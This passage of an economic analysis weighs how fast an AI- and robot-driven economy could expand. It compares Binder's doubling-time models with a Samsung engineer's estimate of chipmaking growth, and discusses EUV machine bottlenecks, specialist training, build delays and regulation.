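| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and less fossil fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
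| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

If the economy reinvests everything, output therefore doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The last row is an illustration, because nobody knows how much people would choose to consume. Binder thinks competition between companies and between countries would keep investment high.

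In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of output today to 17 percent, and construction from 4.7 percent to almost 20 percent. Making robots would take only 1.4 percent. According to Binder, today's economy doesn't grow like this mainly because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the calculation assumes that AI and robots can already do all the work and gives no evidence about when that will happen.

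### The slower path from today's economy

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the economy as it is. A planner decides which industries to expand, while people go on consuming at least as much as they do now. Machinery and metals can double within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Of the important industries, energy takes the longest to double, because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of expensive equipment.

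Binder therefore uses energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size. He finds that energy production would double in about four to five years under the most plausible assumptions. If the economy invests half of its output and new equipment takes half a year to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

The number of robots in this calculation passes 20 million around the fourth year, which is about 800 times the number of humanoids that manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026. Most of the robots would presumably not be humanoids, but somebody would still have to build the factories that make them.

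### The estimate of 16.8 to 18.2 percent

The Samsung engineer considers the narrower question of how much faster the world could add chipmaking capacity if AI did all office work at ten times human speed. SEMI expects capacity for advanced chips to grow by 14 percent a year. The engineer thinks AI could raise that growth rate by only 20 to 30 percent, to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent, even with capable humanoid robots. Capacity would then double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3.

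The engineer calls the figure of 20 to 30 percent a guess and applies it to the next two to three years. The engineer bases it on the bottlenecks discussed in earlier sections, such as EUV machines and test wafers, but doesn't calculate it from them.

Over three years, the engineer and Binder disagree less than their doubling times suggest. An American fab takes about 38 months from permitting to its first wafers, so a fab whose planning began the day such AI arrived would produce nothing in that time. AI could mainly help existing fabs and those already under construction. On the assumptions in the table below, the energy output in Binder's estimate wouldn't double in three years either.

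| Projection | Size after 3 years (today = 1) | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip capacity, 14% a year | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Advanced chip capacity, 16.8–18.2% a year | 1.6–1.7 | 4.7–5.3 |
| Energy output, Binder's path with half of output invested | Less than 2 | About 11–16 |

The ten-year figures are extrapolations. The chip figures extend the engineer's rates well beyond the period those rates were meant for. The energy figures are based on the assumption that each doubling after the second takes between 20 months and 2.3 years. Twenty months is Binder's long-run figure for an economy that invests half its output.

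Different assumptions explain much of the remaining gap. Binder assumes that robots can do any physical job and that every industry can expand at once, so robots could also build new factories for ASML's suppliers. The engineer mostly considers robots as replacements for technicians in an otherwise unchanged supply chain, and doubts they would be reliable enough.

But time and assumptions don't explain everything. In the conclusion, the engineer repeats the limit of 20 to 30 percent without mentioning the two to three years. The engineer also says it would count against this conclusion if ASML used AI to go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML currently plans for about 110 in 2028, roughly half that number.

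### Do the averages hide ASML?

The table's 398 industries are too broad to describe chipmaking well, though they are detailed by economists' standards. The table has no separate row for EUV machines, and it describes 2017, the year before ASML shipped its first one for high-volume production. Binder also leaves out foreign trade, so the calculation in effect assumes that American machinery makers can supply whatever a fab needs. The figures for how much equipment an industry needs are even less detailed. They cover only about 70 broad groups, so a leading-edge fab presumably shares its figure with much simpler electronics factories.

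Readers raised this problem in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One thought it very plausible that advanced chips would become the main bottleneck, perhaps only after the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies can compensate for long delivery times by producing more at once. He said he hadn't investigated the question in detail. In part four of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that the long supply chains behind chips and robots could be more limiting than energy or raw materials.

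A product can be a bottleneck even if it makes up a small share of total cost. If every new fab needs ten EUV machines and ASML can deliver only enough for eight fabs, a ninth has to wait, however little the machines cost. In Binder's test, the economy still doubles in about 1.5 years when robots and computing are ten times as expensive and plants run day and night. This is a useful test of high prices, but buyers in it can still get as much as they are willing to pay for.

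How much this matters to the wider economy depends on how many chips robots need. On Binder's central estimate, a server with eight AI chips can control about 30 robots, so 20 million robots would need about 5.3 million chips. But how much computing matches a human brain is extremely uncertain. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, they would need more than 500 million chips, and EUV machines could hold back the whole economy. Robots that could run on older types of chips would avoid much of this problem.

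In either case, growth in the supply of advanced chips depends on EUV machines. If the wafer capacity ASML adds each year kept growing at 45 percent, the rate it expects for 2027, total EUV capacity would eventually double about every 22 months. That is much faster than the engineer expects, but slower than Binder's yearly doubling. Sustaining that growth would also require Zeiss to keep expanding its mirror production for much longer than the present plan covers.

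Binder also expects growth to speed up when industries change their methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he shows that older American factories often used more workers and less equipment for the same output. Cheap robots would make some of those methods attractive again, and together with other changes this could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. This may help a steel mill, but a chipmaker has no decades-old method of making leading-edge chips to return to.

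### Can freed workers do the last tasks?

Robots may learn most jobs in the chain long before they learn all of them. Binder argues that a few missing tasks might not limit production much, because workers freed from the automated tasks could do them. Suppose 100 workers spend 5 percent of their time on tasks that machines can't do. If machines take over the rest and all 100 people move to the missing tasks, they can support 20 times as much production before anyone has to hire more workers. Binder expects that AI will probably have learned the last tasks by then.

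How much production can grow depends heavily on the share of work people still do. If they do 20 percent of the work, production can grow fivefold, and if they do half, it can only double. That share may differ widely between industries. For example, robots might do 95 percent of the work in the economy as a whole but only half the work of installing process tools.

The argument also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. Many of them probably could if the last task were connecting cables under AI guidance, since a former bricklayer or office worker might learn that in weeks or months. The argument is much weaker if the last task is specialist work such as aligning EUV mirrors.

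Suppose, as in the earlier example, that training takes two years and each specialist can teach one newcomer at a time. A twentyfold increase in specialists then takes almost nine years if all of them teach, and about 27 if only one in four has time to. Halving the training time would cut the 27 years to about 13, still far too long for an economy meant to double every year. A company could expand faster by redesigning the task or by using AI to let each specialist do more, but it would have to do so before the shortage of specialists became serious.

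Economists often make a related argument with models in which every task is essential, so unlimited steel and robots can't make up for a missing seal or an uninspected mirror. Growth slows as the remaining tasks take up more of the available time and money. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, a speaker similarly says of AI research that growth may escape one bottleneck only to run into another that the models left out. The speaker adds that simple models can also be wrong in the other direction.

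Binder's argument is probably sound for the parts of the chain that employ the most people. Freed workers could do much of the remaining construction and basic maintenance. But an expansion that depends on a few hundred specialists could stall even if millions of other people were available to work.

### Would more money shorten the waits?

A fab earns nothing while crews build it, and this slows growth even if the builder has plenty of money. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple model of the effect. Suppose each dollar of working equipment produces r dollars of new equipment a year, and new equipment takes L years to start working. The growth rate g must then satisfy:

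g = r × e^(−gL)

If r is 1 and there is no delay, the economy doubles in about eight months. Binder counts roughly half of the building time as delay, because builders spend the money gradually. The 19.8-month schedule for machines working alone therefore has a delay of about ten months, which raises the doubling time to 14 months. Today's 38-month schedule has a delay of about 19 months and a doubling time of 18 months. Adding a full year to that delay for the ramp raises the doubling time to 22 months.

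With that last delay, equipment that produced twice as much would cut the doubling time only from 22 months to 16. Better robots therefore help less and less if the waits stay the same. Even with these long waits, though, production can double in less than two years. If a mirror takes a year to make, a company with enough instruments and skills can have ten times as many next year by starting ten times as many now.

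Queues for equipment are harder to deal with. Binder counts how long a product takes to make but not how long a customer waits behind earlier orders, because new factories could shorten the queue. Leaving out the wait is reasonable for a long-run growth rate, but it understates the delay for a company that needs an EUV machine soon.

His fastest cases also assume that AI removes all regulatory delay and cuts the time a wafer spends in the fab from 90 days to about 30. In the earlier example, a wafer that never had to wait needed 36 days of processing and transport, so reaching 30 days would require faster processing as well as better scheduling.

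Money has shortened some delays but not others. ASML is now raising its output quickly, but its first EUV machine for high-volume production still came six years after its customers helped pay for the research in 2012.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers the same problem for the whole economy and defines explosive growth as 30 percent a year or more. It concludes that a shortage of physical equipment would prevent such growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew. China has sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent, roughly half the explosive rate. But it is easier for a country to copy existing factories than for a company to multiply its output of a machine that no one else can make.

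The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises models of this kind for depending on a "knife-edge" assumption. Growth continues at the same rate only if doubling all the equipment exactly doubles output. If each doubling of equipment yields even slightly less than double the output, growth eventually slows.

The economy could grow very large before its growth became slow. Suppose output grows in proportion to equipment raised to the power 0.9. A tenfold increase in equipment would then reduce the growth rate by about 21 percent. With a power of 0.7, the same increase would halve the growth rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates that explosive growth requires a power of only about 0.68, not 1. It adds that the period of faster growth might still be short, and might end before growth reached 30 percent a year.

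### Would regulation stop the expansion or move it?

Binder thinks regulation will slow the spread of robots but probably can't stop it. If one American state bans them, companies can build in the next one, and that state gets the profits. If the United States bans them and China doesn't, China will soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would leave other countries free to go ahead. When production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output, so the pressure to lift a ban would keep growing.

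Forethought also thinks permissive countries would have an advantage once growth depended on building many factories. It names China and Saudi Arabia as countries that may be willing and able to expand industry quickly, and suggests authoritarian governments might have an advantage over democratic ones.

Companies already choose between places this way, as SpaceX did before settling on Texas. The argument is therefore convincing about where to build a single fab, at least among countries that can buy the same tools.

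Even in a country that welcomed automated fabs, expanding the whole chip chain would require equipment from a few foreign companies, as China has found with EUV machines. The country would need Dutch permission to import those machines, and probably the cooperation of Germany, Japan and the United States, where other essential suppliers are based. These governments could slow an expansion far beyond their own borders, as long as they agreed and nobody else learned to make the tools. If China developed its own EUV machines in the 2030s, these governments would lose much of that power.

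Local consent could also limit expansion. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a summary of the interview with Binder, says that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. Companies could keep up that pace despite slow permits by applying years in advance for many sites at once, but officials and residents would have to approve twice as many sites each year as the year before. A country that began with ten projects the size of Terafab and doubled that number ten times would have more than 10,000 of them. At almost 5,000 acres each, they would cover about as much land as Kansas.
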